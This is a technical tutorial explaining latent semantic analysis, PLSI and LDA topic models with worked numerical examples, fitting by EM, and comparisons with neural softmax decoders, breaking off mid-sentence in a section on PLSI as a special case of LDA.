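# PLSI and LDA as generative topic models, and how they compare with neural decoders

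## Word counts, latent variables and decoders

A topic model is a statistical model of a collection of texts. It explains the words of each document as random draws from a few word distributions, called topics, that the whole collection shares. One topic might give high probability to *film*, *music* and *actor*, another to *tax*, *budget* and *billion*, and a newspaper article about arts funding would draw words from both. A fitting procedure finds the topics from the word counts, without any document labels.

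PLSI and LDA set the pattern for the field. *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (Hofmann, 1999) introduced PLSI, which is also called PLSA or the aspect model. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced LDA, which keeps PLSI's way of mixing topics and adds a probability distribution over the mixtures. In both models, "topic" is a convenient name for a latent variable. Blei and colleagues write in a footnote that they "make no epistemological claims" for these variables beyond their use in representing distributions over words.

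Many neural networks for text end in a stage that resembles a topic model, turning a short vector of numbers into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. This resemblance raises the question of whether a person can read that vector as a mixture of topics. Answering it requires some background, starting with word counts.

### Counting words

Three one-line documents are enough for a working example. They come from *Latent Semantic Indexing (LSI) An Example*, an exercise based on a textbook by Grossman and Frieder. Document 1 reads "Shipment of gold damaged in a fire", document 2 reads "Delivery of silver arrived in a silver truck", and document 3 reads "Shipment of gold arrived in a truck". Without the little words *a*, *in* and *of*, the vocabulary has eight words, and the counts are these:

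| Document | arrived | damaged | delivery | fire | gold | shipment | silver | truck | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

This is the document-word count matrix, with M = 3 rows and V = 8 columns. Dividing each row by its total gives the observed distribution of words in each document, p(w|d):

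| Document | arrived | damaged | delivery | fire | gold | shipment | silver | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The counts omit word order, so "Truck arrived in a gold shipment" would produce the same row as document 3. Ignoring order is called the bag-of-words assumption. In probability theory it amounts to exchangeability, meaning that every reordering of the same words has the same probability. Blei and colleagues point out that exchangeability is weaker than independence. In an exchangeable model, the word *fire* can still make *damaged* more likely elsewhere in the document, because both words are evidence of what the document is about.

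The bag-of-words assumption loses information about phrases. When Blei and colleagues ran LDA on a newswire article about a donation to Lincoln Center, the model could split the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" among several topics, because a bag of words doesn't record that the four words were next to each other.

Each normalised row is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The set of all such lists is a simplex. With a vocabulary of three words, the simplex is a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one word and whose centre gives all three words equal probability. With eight words, it has seven dimensions. In any number of dimensions, a weighted average of points in the simplex is also in the simplex, provided the weights are non-negative and sum to one. An average of word distributions is therefore always a word distribution. Topic models rely on this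 property at every step, whereas the method that came before them can produce results outside the simplex.

### Latent semantic analysis

That method is latent semantic analysis (LSA), also known as latent semantic indexing. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990), Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues wanted a search engine that could find relevant documents even when they shared no words with the query. As evidence that such mismatches are common, they cite earlier work in which two people chose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time.

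Their tool was the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix N into a product

N = U Σ Vᵀ,

where the columns of U and V have length one and are orthogonal to each other, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative "singular values" in decreasing order. Keep the K largest singular values, set the others to zero, and multiply the matrices back together. The outcome is the best approximation to N, in the sense of least squared error, among all matrices of rank K or less. Each document now has a description K numbers long. Deerwester and colleagues used about 100.

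This works well for search, at least in their small demonstration. They used the titles of nine technical memoranda, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory, and kept two dimensions. The query "human computer interaction" was then close to all five titles in the first group, including two that shared no indexed word with it, and far from the graph theory titles. They had chosen the titles so that two dimensions would be enough, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it succeeds.

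The trouble appears when one looks at the reconstructed matrix. For the three documents above, K = 2 gives:

| Document | arrived | damaged | delivery | fire | gold | shipment | silver | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.62 | −0.17 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1.08 | −0.34 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.13 | −0.17 | 0.93 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

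Some of these values are useful for search. Document 1 never mentions a truck, but it has a positive score for *truck* because document 3 links trucks to shipments of gold. But document 1 also has a score of −0.34 for *silver*, which makes no sense as a word count. In the reconstruction of the nine titles, 25 of the 108 entries are negative, including −0.30 for *graph* in a title about systems engineering.

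Dividing a row with both positive and negative entries by its total can't turn it into probabilities, because some entries would still be negative. The leading direction in the decomposition of a table of counts has no negative entries, but later directions must be orthogonal to it, which in a table like this one forces them to mix positive and negative entries. *Latent semantic indexing*, a textbook section by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, suggests viewing each dimension as a cluster and a document's value on it as fractional membership. Negative values are hard to interpret this way. In the example with gold and silver, documents 1 and 3 have values of about 1.7 and 1.0 on the second dimension, but document 2 has −1.1.

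Deerwester and colleagues state that they "make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors" in LSA, and they judged the method by whether it retrieved the right documents. Hofmann objected that LSA minimizes squared error, which suits measurements with Gaussian noise but not word counts, and so gives no account of how a document's words might have arisen. PLSI was his attempt to keep the compression and add a probability model.

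### One topic per document, or one per word

These probability models use latent variables, which are not observed and must be inferred from the data. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) describes their standard components. The prior p(z) is the distribution of the latent variable before any data are observed. The likelihood p(x|z) describes how the latent variable produces the data. The posterior p(z|x) describes which values of z are plausible given the data. For text, x is the words and z is a topic.

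The simplest model has no latent variable at all. In the unigram model every word of every document comes from a single distribution, and the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its words. Adding one latent topic per document gives the mixture of unigrams. To generate a document, draw a topic z once, then draw all N words from that topic's distribution:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = Σ_z p(z) Π_n p(w_n|z).

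Now suppose there are K = 2 topics, copied by hand from the first two documents. Topic 1 gives probability 0.25 each to *damaged*, *fire*, *gold* and *shipment*. Topic 2 gives 0.4 to *silver* and 0.2 each to *arrived*, *delivery* and *truck*. Document 3 contains *shipment*, *gold*, *arrived* and *truck*. Its probability is zero under topic 1, which never produces *arrived*, and also under topic 2, which never produces *gold*. The mixture of unigrams therefore gives an ordinary sentence probability zero.

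Topic models draw a fresh topic for every word. Each document has its own topic proportions θ, a set of K non-negative weights that sum to one, and for each word the model first draws a topic according to θ and then a word from that topic. In the formula the sum moves inside the product:

p(w₁, …, w_N|θ) = Π_n Σ_k θ_k p(w_n|z=k).

With θ = (0.5, 0.5), the probability of document 3 is no longer zero. *Shipment* and *gold* each have probability 0.125, and *arrived* and *truck* each have probability 0.1, so the document's probability is their product, about 0.00016.

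This model assumes that a word is conditionally independent of its document given its topic, so once the topic is known, the document gives no further information about which word it is. For example, topic 1 produces *gold* with probability 0.25 in both document 1 and document 3. Documents can differ only through the K numbers in θ, which is why those numbers are worth examining.

Hofmann addresses the similarity between the mixture of unigrams and PLSI. Their formulas for p(w|d) look alike because both average over topics, but the mixture of unigrams weights them by a posterior over clusters and PLSI by the document's topic proportions. The posterior expresses uncertainty about which single topic produced the document, so it concentrates on one cluster as the document gets longer. Topic proportions can stay mixed however long the document is, as in a long article that is half about budgets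 throughout.

Blei and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. The K topics are points in the simplex of word distributions, and they span a smaller simplex inside it. A mixture of unigrams can place a document only at a corner of the smaller simplex, whereas a topic model can place it anywhere inside.

The usual way to compare such models is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives to each word of a test set:

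perplexity = exp( − Σ_d log p(w_d) / Σ_d N_d ),

where w_d stands for all the words of test document d and N_d for their number. Lower is better, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over V words has perplexity V. For document 3 the hand-made topic model scores 8.9, slightly worse than the 8 one would get from even guessing, because more than half of its probability goes to words such as *silver* and *fire* that the document does not contain. A mixture of unigrams with the same two topics has infinite perplexity.

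The mixture of unigrams does almost as badly on real corpora. On a collection of Associated Press articles, Blei and colleagues report a perplexity of 22,266 with two topics and 2.39 × 10¹⁵⁰ with a hundred. Topics become narrower as their number grows, so a new article is nearly certain to include some word that its one assigned topic almost never produces. Smoothing, which gives every word at least a little probability in every topic, reduces the perplexities to the thousands.

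Hofmann also used perplexity to compare PLSI with LSA on 1,033 medical abstracts. A unigram model scored 3073, LSA 1647 and PLSI 936. LSA's signed entries aren't probabilities, so he converted them using a method from Coccaro and Jurafsky. The gap between LSA and PLSI is wide, though perplexity favours PLSI because PLSI is fitted for high likelihood and LSA for small squared error.

### Encoders, decoders and softmax

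Neural networks have another way of getting from signed numbers to probabilities. Softmax takes a list of scores u₁, …, u_V, which may be any real numbers, exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

softmax(u)_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j).

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the phrase "So long and thanks for", a language model has scores of 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Softmax gives every finite score, even a negative one, a probability above zero, whereas a topic can assign a word zero probability. Applying softmax to the rows of an LSA reconstruction would also produce points in the simplex, but the decomposition fitted those entries as counts, and softmax would treat them as logarithms of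 probabilities.

A model's encoder maps an input to its latent vector, and its decoder maps a latent vector back to the data. LSA has a simple version of both. One matrix multiplication converts a new document's counts to K coordinates, and another converts the coordinates back to approximate counts. A variational autoencoder, which Chen places in the same family of latent variable models as LDA, uses neural networks for both. The decoder defines the likelihood, and the encoder approximates the posterior.

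"Decoder" has more than one meaning, which can confuse readers. Jurafsky and Martin use the word only for a whole network that generates text from left to right, such as GPT or Claude. In a narrower sense, a decoder is a map from a latent vector to a distribution over words. The final stage of a text-generating network is a decoder in this sense, because it turns internal vectors into scores and the scores into word probabilities.

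In that narrower sense, a topic model also has a decoder. The latent vector is θ, and the decoder averages the K topics using θ as the weights. Anyone can inspect it by printing the most probable words of each topic and looking at how much of each topic a document uses. A typical neural decoder multiplies its latent vector by a weight matrix and applies softmax. It also turns a vector into a distribution over words, but the vector's coordinates may be negative and need not sum to a fixed value, and no coordinate has its own word distribution unless someone constructs one.

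The first part of the task is to fit a topic model and establish when its topics can be trusted. The second is to find out whether the coordinates of a neural model's latent vector, or coordinates along the directions that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network's internal activations, also work as weights on word distributions that a person can interpret.

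## How PLSI factorises the words of a document

PLSI treats a collection as a list of pairs, each made up of a word w and the document d that contains it. The model chooses a document with probability p(d), then draws a topic z from p(z|d) and a word from p(w|z), as in the previous section. Because the topic is hidden, the probability of a pair is a sum over every topic that could have produced it.

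The rules of probability alone give

p(d, w) = p(d) Σ_z p(z|d) p(w|z, d).

So far this is true of any collection, because p(w|z, d) allows every document its own version of every topic. PLSI's assumption that word and document are independent given the topic means that p(w|z, d) = p(w|z). Substituting this and dividing by p(d) gives

p(w|d) = Σ_z p(w|z) p(z|d).

In PLSI, a document can influence its words only through z. Hofmann calls z a "bottleneck variable" because it usually has far fewer possible values than there are documents or words. For example, the Associated Press corpus that Blei and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 23,075 words, and they trained on about 14,700 of its articles. A table with a separate word distribution for every article would hold about 339 million numbers, and the best-fitting table would copy each article's word frequencies. PLSI with 100 topics has only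 about 3.8 million numbers, too few to copy every article's frequencies, so it fits best when its topics capture patterns that many articles share.

Bayes' rule turns the formula into a symmetric form. Since p(d)p(z|d) = p(z)p(d|z),

p(d, w) = Σ_z p(z) p(d|z) p(w|z).

Documents and words now play the same role, and each topic has a distribution over documents as well as one over words. In matrix form, the joint probabilities p(d,w) are P = Û Σ̂ V̂ᵀ, where Û holds the p(d|z), V̂ holds the p(w|z), and Σ̂ has the p(z) on its diagonal. This has the same form as the singular value decomposition behind LSA, with p(z) in place of the singular values, but the columns of Û and V̂ are probability distributions, so they are non-negative, sum to one, and need not be orthogonal. In the conditional version, the matrix of p(w|d) is the product ΘB, where the rows of Θ are the topic proportions θ_d and the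 rows of B are the topics β_k.

### A document with four words

Suppose the vocabulary is *goal*, *match*, *vote* and *party*, and there are two topics, A mostly about sport and B mostly about politics. The probability of *goal* is 0.50 under topic A and 0.02 under topic B. In a document with topic proportions θ = (0.7, 0.3), its probability is therefore 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.356. The table gives the probabilities for the other words, along with the counts from a ten-word document and two columns that the next paragraphs explain.

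| Word | Topic A | Topic B | Mixture | Count | Responsibility of A | Count credited to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.356 | 4 | 0.98 | 3.93 |
| match | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.296 | 3 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| vote | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.164 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| party | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.184 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The simplex for four words is a tetrahedron, and the two topics are points inside it. They span a smaller simplex, the line segment between them, and this document lies seven tenths of the way from B to A. Each word's topic is either A or B, but the document can lie anywhere on the segment. With these topics, PLSI cannot produce a word distribution off the segment. For example, no choice of θ can give *party* a probability above 0.38.

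The document's actual word frequencies are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so θ = (0.7, 0.3) is probably not the best choice. The standard way to improve it is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates two steps. With the topics fixed, one round goes as follows.

The E-step asks, for each word, how likely it is that each topic produced it. Bayes' rule gives

p(z|d, w) = p(w|z) p(z|d) / Σ_z′ p(w|z′) p(z′|d),

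which statisticians call the responsibility of topic z for the word. For *match*, topic A's responsibility is 0.7 × 0.38 / 0.296 = 0.90. For *party* it is 0.07 / 0.184 = 0.38.

The M-step multiplies each responsibility by the word's count, adds up the results and divides by the document's length. Topic A is responsible for about 7.47 of the ten words, so its new proportion is 0.747, and topic B's is 0.253. The document's perplexity falls from 3.66 to 3.63. Further rounds move A's proportion to about 0.79, where it settles. The mixture is then (0.398, 0.320, 0.122, 0.160), which is close to the observed frequencies but not equal to them, because they don't lie on the segment.

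Hofmann's *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Indexing* describes this end point as a projection of the observed frequencies p̂ onto the small simplex. It is the point p on that simplex that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σ_w p̂(w) log( p̂(w) / p(w) ). LSA also projects documents onto a smaller space, but it minimises squared error.

The word *party* is nearly four times as probable under topic B as under topic A, yet A's responsibility for it is more than a third because the rest of the document leans towards sport. In a document with θ = (0.1, 0.9), A's responsibility for the same word would be only 0.03. PLSI can therefore assign a word with several meanings to different topics in different documents, whereas LSA gives it the same position in all of them. But PLSI ignores word order, so both occurrences of *party* in the first document get the same responsibilities, even if one refers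 to a political party and the other to a celebration after the match.

Fitting θ to a new text while keeping the topics fixed is called folding-in, and Hofmann used it for search queries. He folded one test query, with the words *aid*, *food*, *medical*, *people*, *UN* and *war*, into four topics from a collection of broadcast news, on Bosnia, Iraq, Rwanda and the Kobe earthquake. Taken alone, *UN* fits the Bosnia topic best. After one round of EM, the Rwanda topic had the largest proportion, but the other three together still had more than half. Over further rounds, the other words in the query raised Rwanda's proportion, which increased that topic's responsibility for every word, including *UN*.

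### Fitting topics and proportions together

In a real collection the topics are unknown too. The aim is to choose all the p(w|z) and p(z|d) so as to maximise the log-likelihood

L = Σ_d Σ_w n(d, w) log Σ_z p(w|z) p(z|d),

where n(d, w) is the count of word w in document d. The sum inside the logarithm rules out a direct solution. EM works instead with

Σ_d Σ_w n(d, w) Σ_z p(z|d, w) log[ p(w|z) p(z|d) ],

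in which the responsibilities, computed from the current parameters, act as fixed weights. Up to a constant, this expression is never greater than L, and it equals L at the current parameters. Any change that raises it therefore raises L by at least as much. Hofmann (2001), in *Unsupervised Learning by Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis*, maximises it with Lagrange multipliers, which keep each distribution summing to one, and obtains

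p(w|z) ∝ Σ_d n(d, w) p(z|d, w),

p(z|d) = Σ_w n(d, w) p(z|d, w) / N_d,

where N_d is the length of document d. The second formula is the M-step from the example. The first builds each topic from the counts credited to it across the whole collection. Full EM starts from random values and alternates between computing responsibilities and applying both formulas. Hofmann found that 20 to 50 rounds were typically enough, each taking time proportional to K times the number of distinct document-word pairs.

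EM guarantees only a local maximum, so different starting values can lead to different topics. In Hofmann's experiments the quality of the fit varied little between starts, and overfitting was the bigger problem. For example, if the four-word document were the whole training set, one round of full EM would change topic A to (0.53, 0.36, 0.01, 0.10), change topic B to match, and reproduce the observed frequencies of the ten words exactly, but the fitted model would probably predict the next ten words poorly. A large collection with few topics doesn't allow an exact fit, but maximum likelihood still favours the closest fit available.

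One remedy is early stopping. Set part of the data aside, check the perplexity on it after every round, and stop once it no longer improves. Hofmann preferred a second remedy, tempered EM, which changes the E-step to

p_β(z|d, w) = [ p(w|z) p(z|d) ]^β / Σ_z′ [ p(w|z′) p(z′|d) ]^β.

With β = 1 this is ordinary EM. Smaller values pull the responsibilities towards equality. In the four-word example, β = 0.5 lowers topic A's responsibility for *goal* from 0.98 to 0.88 and raises its responsibility for *vote* from 0.09 to 0.23. Each count is then spread more evenly across the topics, which makes it harder for a topic to fit chance patterns in a few documents.

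To choose β, Hofmann first ran EM at β = 1 with early stopping. He then multiplied β by a factor below one and continued for as long as the held-out perplexity improved, and repeated this until lowering β no longer helped. The name comes from physics, where β would be an inverse temperature. (The earlier indexing paper has a slightly different version, which leaves p(z) outside the power.)

Hofmann tested the method on 15,863 broadcast news stories, about seven million words, with 128 topics. Tempering gave lower perplexity than early stopping on every sample he tried, from a thirty-second of the collection up to all of it, but took about twice as many rounds. So more data did not eliminate overfitting, at least at that scale. On a collection of aeronautics abstracts, the model trained to convergence at β = 1 made search results worse.

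### The same model as a matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) came from a different tradition, without any story about drawing topics. It approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative matrices. For the count table, write the approximation as GT, with one row of G per document and one row of T per topic. A common measure of the error is the generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence

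D = Σ_d Σ_w [ n(d, w) log( n(d, w) / (GT)_dw ) − n(d, w) + (GT)_dw ].

If each row of T sums to one and each row of G sums to the length of its document, the last two terms of D cancel when summed. The only part of D that still depends on G and T is then −Σ_d Σ_w n(d, w) log (GT)_dw. This is PLSI's negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, when T holds the topics and each row of G holds a document's topic proportions multiplied by its length. For the four-word document, the row of G would be about (7.9, 2.1).

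The equivalence dates to *Relation between PLSA and NMF and implications* (Gaussier and Goutte, 2005), which showed that PLSI solves the NMF problem under this loss. *On the Connection Between Non-negative Matrix Factorization and Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Geiger and Park, 2024) gives an explicit conversion. It divides each row of T by its sum and multiplies the matching column of G by the same number, which leaves the product unchanged. It then divides each row of G by the length of its document. The result is an optimal PLSI solution, because an optimal factorisation under this loss always reproduces the total count of every document.

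NMF and PLSI can return different topics even when they optimise the same objective. Ding, Li and Peng (2008), in *On the equivalence between Non-negative Matrix Factorization and Probabilistic Latent Semantic Indexing*, found in experiments that the usual algorithms behave differently, and proposed a hybrid that alternates between the two so that each can escape the other's local optima. Zhang, Ding and Tang (2011), in *Note on Algorithm Differences Between Nonnegative Matrix Factorization And Probabilistic Latent Semantic Indexing*, attributed the difference to PLSI's requirement that the factors sum to one at every step, but observed that adding this normalisation to the standard NMF algorithm does not turn it into PLSI.

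Geiger and Park explain this remaining difference. The standard NMF algorithm updates one matrix, then recomputes the product before updating the other, whereas EM updates both from the same responsibilities. Normalising both matrices and updating them together makes the NMF algorithm identical, step for step, to PLSI's EM algorithm. NMF software can therefore fit a PLSI model, but its topics may differ from those that EM finds on the same data, both because the updates differ and because several factorisations may fit equally well.

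### What Hofmann's experiments found

Hofmann's best-known example is the word *segment*. He fitted 128 topics to 1,568 abstracts of papers on clustering and selected the two topics most likely to produce *segment*. One gave high probability to word stems such as *imag*, *textur*, *color* and *tissu*, and the other to *speaker*, *speech*, *signal* and *sound*. The first topic had a responsibility of 0.951 for *segment* in an abstract about medical images, and the second had a responsibility of 0.867 in an abstract about splitting a signal by its source, with speaker identification as an application.

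The 2001 paper shows four topics for the same word instead of two. Three concern medical images, image sequences and the detection of contours, and the fourth concerns speech. The model evidently separated the word's contexts of use more finely than a dictionary separates meanings, and the number of "senses" a reader sees depends partly on how many topics are printed. Hofmann chose these examples himself. They show that PLSI can separate the uses of a word, but he didn't measure how often it does.

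PLSI trained with tempered EM reduced perplexity on the medical abstracts from 3073 to 936, in a task where the model predicted a document's words from part of its text. On a second dataset, where the model predicted a noun from the adjective before it, perplexity fell from 1316 to 547 with PLSI and to 632 with LSA. Hofmann's largest models had 2,048 topics, and performance was still improving at that size. The medical collection has only 1,033 documents, so the number of topics no longer limits a model that large, and plain maximum likelihood could give every document its own topic. In Hofmann's experiments, early stopping and tempering both kept such large models from overfitting, though tempering gave lower perplexity.

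For the search experiments, Hofmann used four collections of abstracts with queries and expert judgements of which documents were relevant: MED (medicine), CRAN (aeronautics), CACM (computer science) and CISI (library science). He scored each method by its precision (the percentage of retrieved documents that are relevant), averaged over nine levels of recall from 10% to 90%. PLSI can compare a query with a document by their topic proportions, or it can compare the query's words with the document's smoothed word distribution p(w|d). Hofmann added a score from ordinary word matching to both versions, and to LSI. He ran each method on raw word counts and again with weights that favour rare words.

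| Method | MED | CRAN | CACM | CISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, raw counts | 44.3 | 29.9 | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| LSI, raw counts | 51.7 | 28.7 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| PLSI by proportions, raw counts | 63.9 | 35.1 | 22.9 | 18.8 |
| PLSI by words, raw counts | 63.1 | 32.8 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Word matching, weighted | 49.0 | 35.2 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
| LSI, weighted | 64.6 | 38.7 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| PLSI by proportions, weighted | 63.2 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 23.1 |
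| PLSI by words, weighted | 69.5 | 38.9 | 25.3 | 23.3 |

On raw counts, PLSI outperforms LSI by a wide margin, and on two collections LSI does worse than plain word matching. Weighting the words removes most of the difference. LSI then does slightly better on MED than the version of PLSI that compares topic proportions, and equally well on CRAN. Hofmann attributes LSI's trouble with raw counts to its squared error, which frequent words dominate unless weights damp them. A good part of PLSI's advantage on raw counts therefore seems to come from its loss function.

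Averaging PLSI models with different numbers of topics raised the scores further, to 72.1 on MED. Hofmann reported the best of five sizes for single PLSI models and the best of a much finer range of dimensions for LSI, so this selection did not obviously favour PLSI. But he chose both the sizes and the dimensions by their results on the test queries, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

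### Documents outside the training set

PLSI cannot assign a probability to a document outside its training set, a weakness that these experiments partly hide. Its generative process starts by choosing a training document d, and each training document has its own free topic proportions p(z|d). Blei and colleagues call d a "dummy index" into the training set. PLSI cannot handle a new document because the model does not specify which proportions are likely in general.

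Because PLSI fits separate topic proportions for each document, its number of parameters grows with the data. K topics over V words take KV parameters, and the proportions of M documents take another KM (slightly fewer in both cases, since each distribution sums to one). In a model with 100 topics, every thousand documents add about 100,000 parameters. Blei and colleagues consider this linear growth a reason to expect overfitting, and they cite work by Popescul and others in which PLSI overfitted even with tempering.

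One can try to extend PLSI to a new document by assuming that its proportions equal those of some training document, without knowing which, and averaging over all of them:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = Σ_d p(d) Π_n Σ_z p(w_n|z) p(z|d).

This is a proper probability, but it can be very low for a new document. Suppose the training set for the four-word example had one document purely about sport, with θ = (1, 0), and one purely about politics, with θ = (0, 1). A new document reading "goal goal vote vote" would have probability 0.0001 under either set of proportions, and so also on average. Equal proportions would give it 0.0046, about 46 times as much, but no training document has them. On the Associated Press articles, Blei and colleagues found that this method gave a perplexity of 7,052 with two topics, 63,800 with ten and 17.2 million with a hundred. Perplexity worsened with more topics because there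 was less chance that any training article's topics would cover all the words in a new article.

Folding-in avoids the problem by fitting fresh proportions to the new document, and it works well enough for search. But when it is used to assign probabilities, it refits K − 1 parameters to the document being scored, which Blei and colleagues call an unfair advantage. The results aren't even probabilities, as one-word documents in the four-word example show. The best proportions for *goal* put all the weight on topic A and give it 0.50. Likewise, *match* gets 0.38, *vote* 0.50 and *party* 0.38, so the four possible documents sum to 1.76 rather than 1. To score new documents fairly, a model needs a distribution over the proportions themselves, and LDA uses a Dirichlet distribution for this.

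## How LDA adds a model of documents, and how to fit it

Like PLSI, LDA models each document as a mixture of topics, but it draws the document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. It draws the proportions for documents outside the training set from the same distribution, so it can assign a probability to any new text.

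### The generative process

Blei and colleagues define the model by the steps that would produce a document:

1. Draw the number of words, N, from a Poisson distribution.
2. Draw the topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α = (α₁, …, α_K).
3. For each of the N words, draw a topic z_n according to θ, then draw the word w_n from that topic's word distribution.

A document's length N is independent of its topics in this model, so any other distribution of lengths could replace the Poisson, and the formulas below treat N as fixed. LDA draws each word as PLSI does, but adds one draw of θ per document. The parameter α and the topics β stay the same for the whole collection.

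Multiplying the probabilities of these draws gives the joint distribution of everything in the document, hidden or visible:

p(θ, z, w|α, β) = p(θ|α) Π_n p(z_n|θ) p(w_n|z_n, β).

A reader sees only the words. Summing over the hidden topics and integrating over the hidden proportions gives the probability of the words alone:

p(w|α, β) = ∫ p(θ|α) Π_n ( Σ_k θ_k β_{k,w_n} ) dθ.

The sum in brackets, p(w_n|θ), is PLSI's formula for p(w|d) with θ_k in place of p(z|d). So the two models have the same decoder, but PLSI fits one θ to each training document, while LDA averages over all the values that θ could take.

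In the previous section's four-word example, with sport topic A and politics topic B, PLSI gave the new document "goal goal vote vote" a probability of 0.0001 when the only training documents were purely about sport or purely about politics. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between the two topics, LDA gives the same document a probability of 0.0026. LDA's numbers are also proper probabilities. The one-word documents *goal*, *match*, *vote* and *party* get 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24, which sum to 1, whereas their values under folding-in summed to 1.76.

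### What the Dirichlet parameters control

The density of the Dirichlet distribution is

p(θ|α) = [ Γ(Σ_k α_k) / Π_k Γ(α_k) ] Π_k θ_k^(α_k − 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The fraction in front only makes the density integrate to one. On average, topic k has a proportion of α_k / Σ_j α_j, and the larger the sum of the α's, the less documents vary around that average.

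Most software uses a symmetric Dirichlet, in which every α_k has the same value α. At α = 1 the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so all proportions are equally likely. Above 1, the density is highest at equal proportions and falls to zero at the edges of the simplex. Below 1, it rises without limit towards the edges, where some topics have no share at all. With two topics, the effect on documents is as follows:

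| α | Documents with more than 90% from one topic | Documents with 30–70% from each topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 93% |

A value below 1 suits most collections, because a typical article is about a few subjects and not about a hundred.

### Why there should be a distribution over θ

Blei and colleagues justify the extra distribution by appealing to the bag-of-words assumption, which amounts to exchangeability, as the first section explained. A sequence is infinitely exchangeable if reordering any finite set of its items leaves their joint probability unchanged. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, any such sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a random parameter and then drawn every item independently from a distribution that depends on that parameter.

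Applied to the hidden topics of a document's words, the theorem gives

p(w, z) = ∫ p(θ) Π_n p(z_n|θ) p(w_n|z_n) dθ,

where θ is the random parameter. Anyone who ignores the order of the topics, for documents of any length, is therefore committed to some distribution p(θ). The order of the documents does not matter either, so the same reasoning one level up lets every document draw its θ from a common distribution. PLSI ignores both orders but has no such distribution.

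The theorem does not specify p(θ). Blei and colleagues chose the Dirichlet largely for convenience. Given the topic of each word in a document, the posterior distribution of θ is another Dirichlet, with the topic counts added to α, and the fitting algorithms rely on this. But a Dirichlet cannot represent the tendency of two subjects, such as taxes and elections, to appear together. Blei and colleagues suggest a mixture of Dirichlets as one way to allow richer patterns.

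In their first paper on LDA, from 2001, Blei and colleagues advise readers to regard the Dirichlet as part of the likelihood, not a prior on the model's parameters. The Dirichlet describes how documents vary, and data can show that description to be wrong. Most later authors still call it a prior.

### Overfitting in PLSI and LDA

In PLSI with 100 topics on the Associated Press corpus, the topic proportions account for about 1.47 million of the 3.8 million parameters. LDA replaces them with 100 parameters, one α for each topic, regardless of how many articles the collection has.

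Blei and colleagues held out a tenth of the articles and scored them under PLSI by averaging over the training articles. Three of the resulting perplexities appeared in the last section, and the full set is:

| Topics | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7,052 | 17,588 | 63,800 | 252,000 | 5.04 million | 17.2 million | 13.1 million |

A model that gave every word in the vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 23,075, and PLSI with ten or more topics did worse than this. In the plots of the same experiment, LDA's perplexities are between 2,500 and 7,000.

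The table understates how well PLSI can perform, because Blei and colleagues trained it until its likelihood had almost stopped improving, without the early stopping or tempering that Hofmann recommended. Their 2001 paper includes a test more favourable to PLSI, on 2,500 Associated Press articles and 1,400 technical abstracts. Without tempering, PLSI's perplexity was too high to fit on the graph beyond ten topics. With tempering, PLSI did better than the mixture of unigrams but still worse than LDA, even though Blei and colleagues gave it a slight advantage by tuning the tempering on part of the test set. But they still scored new documents by averaging over the training documents, which penalises PLSI for every new mixture of topics.

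Folding-in removes this penalty but gives PLSI an unfair advantage, because it fits the proportions to the test document itself. LDA still had lower perplexity than folded-in PLSI on both the news articles and 5,225 abstracts about the nematode *C. elegans*.

An experiment with film ratings avoids both problems. Blei and colleagues treated each user as a document and the films the user liked as its words. They trained the models on 3,300 users. For each of 390 other users, they then gave the models all but one of the films the user liked and computed the probability of the missing film. Here folding-in uses only the visible films, so PLSI can't adjust to the missing one. LDA again had the lowest perplexity. This is probably the fairest of the comparisons, although it concerns films and not text.

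### PLSI as a special case

PLSI does have an implicit distribution over θ. The posterior density of a document's proportions is

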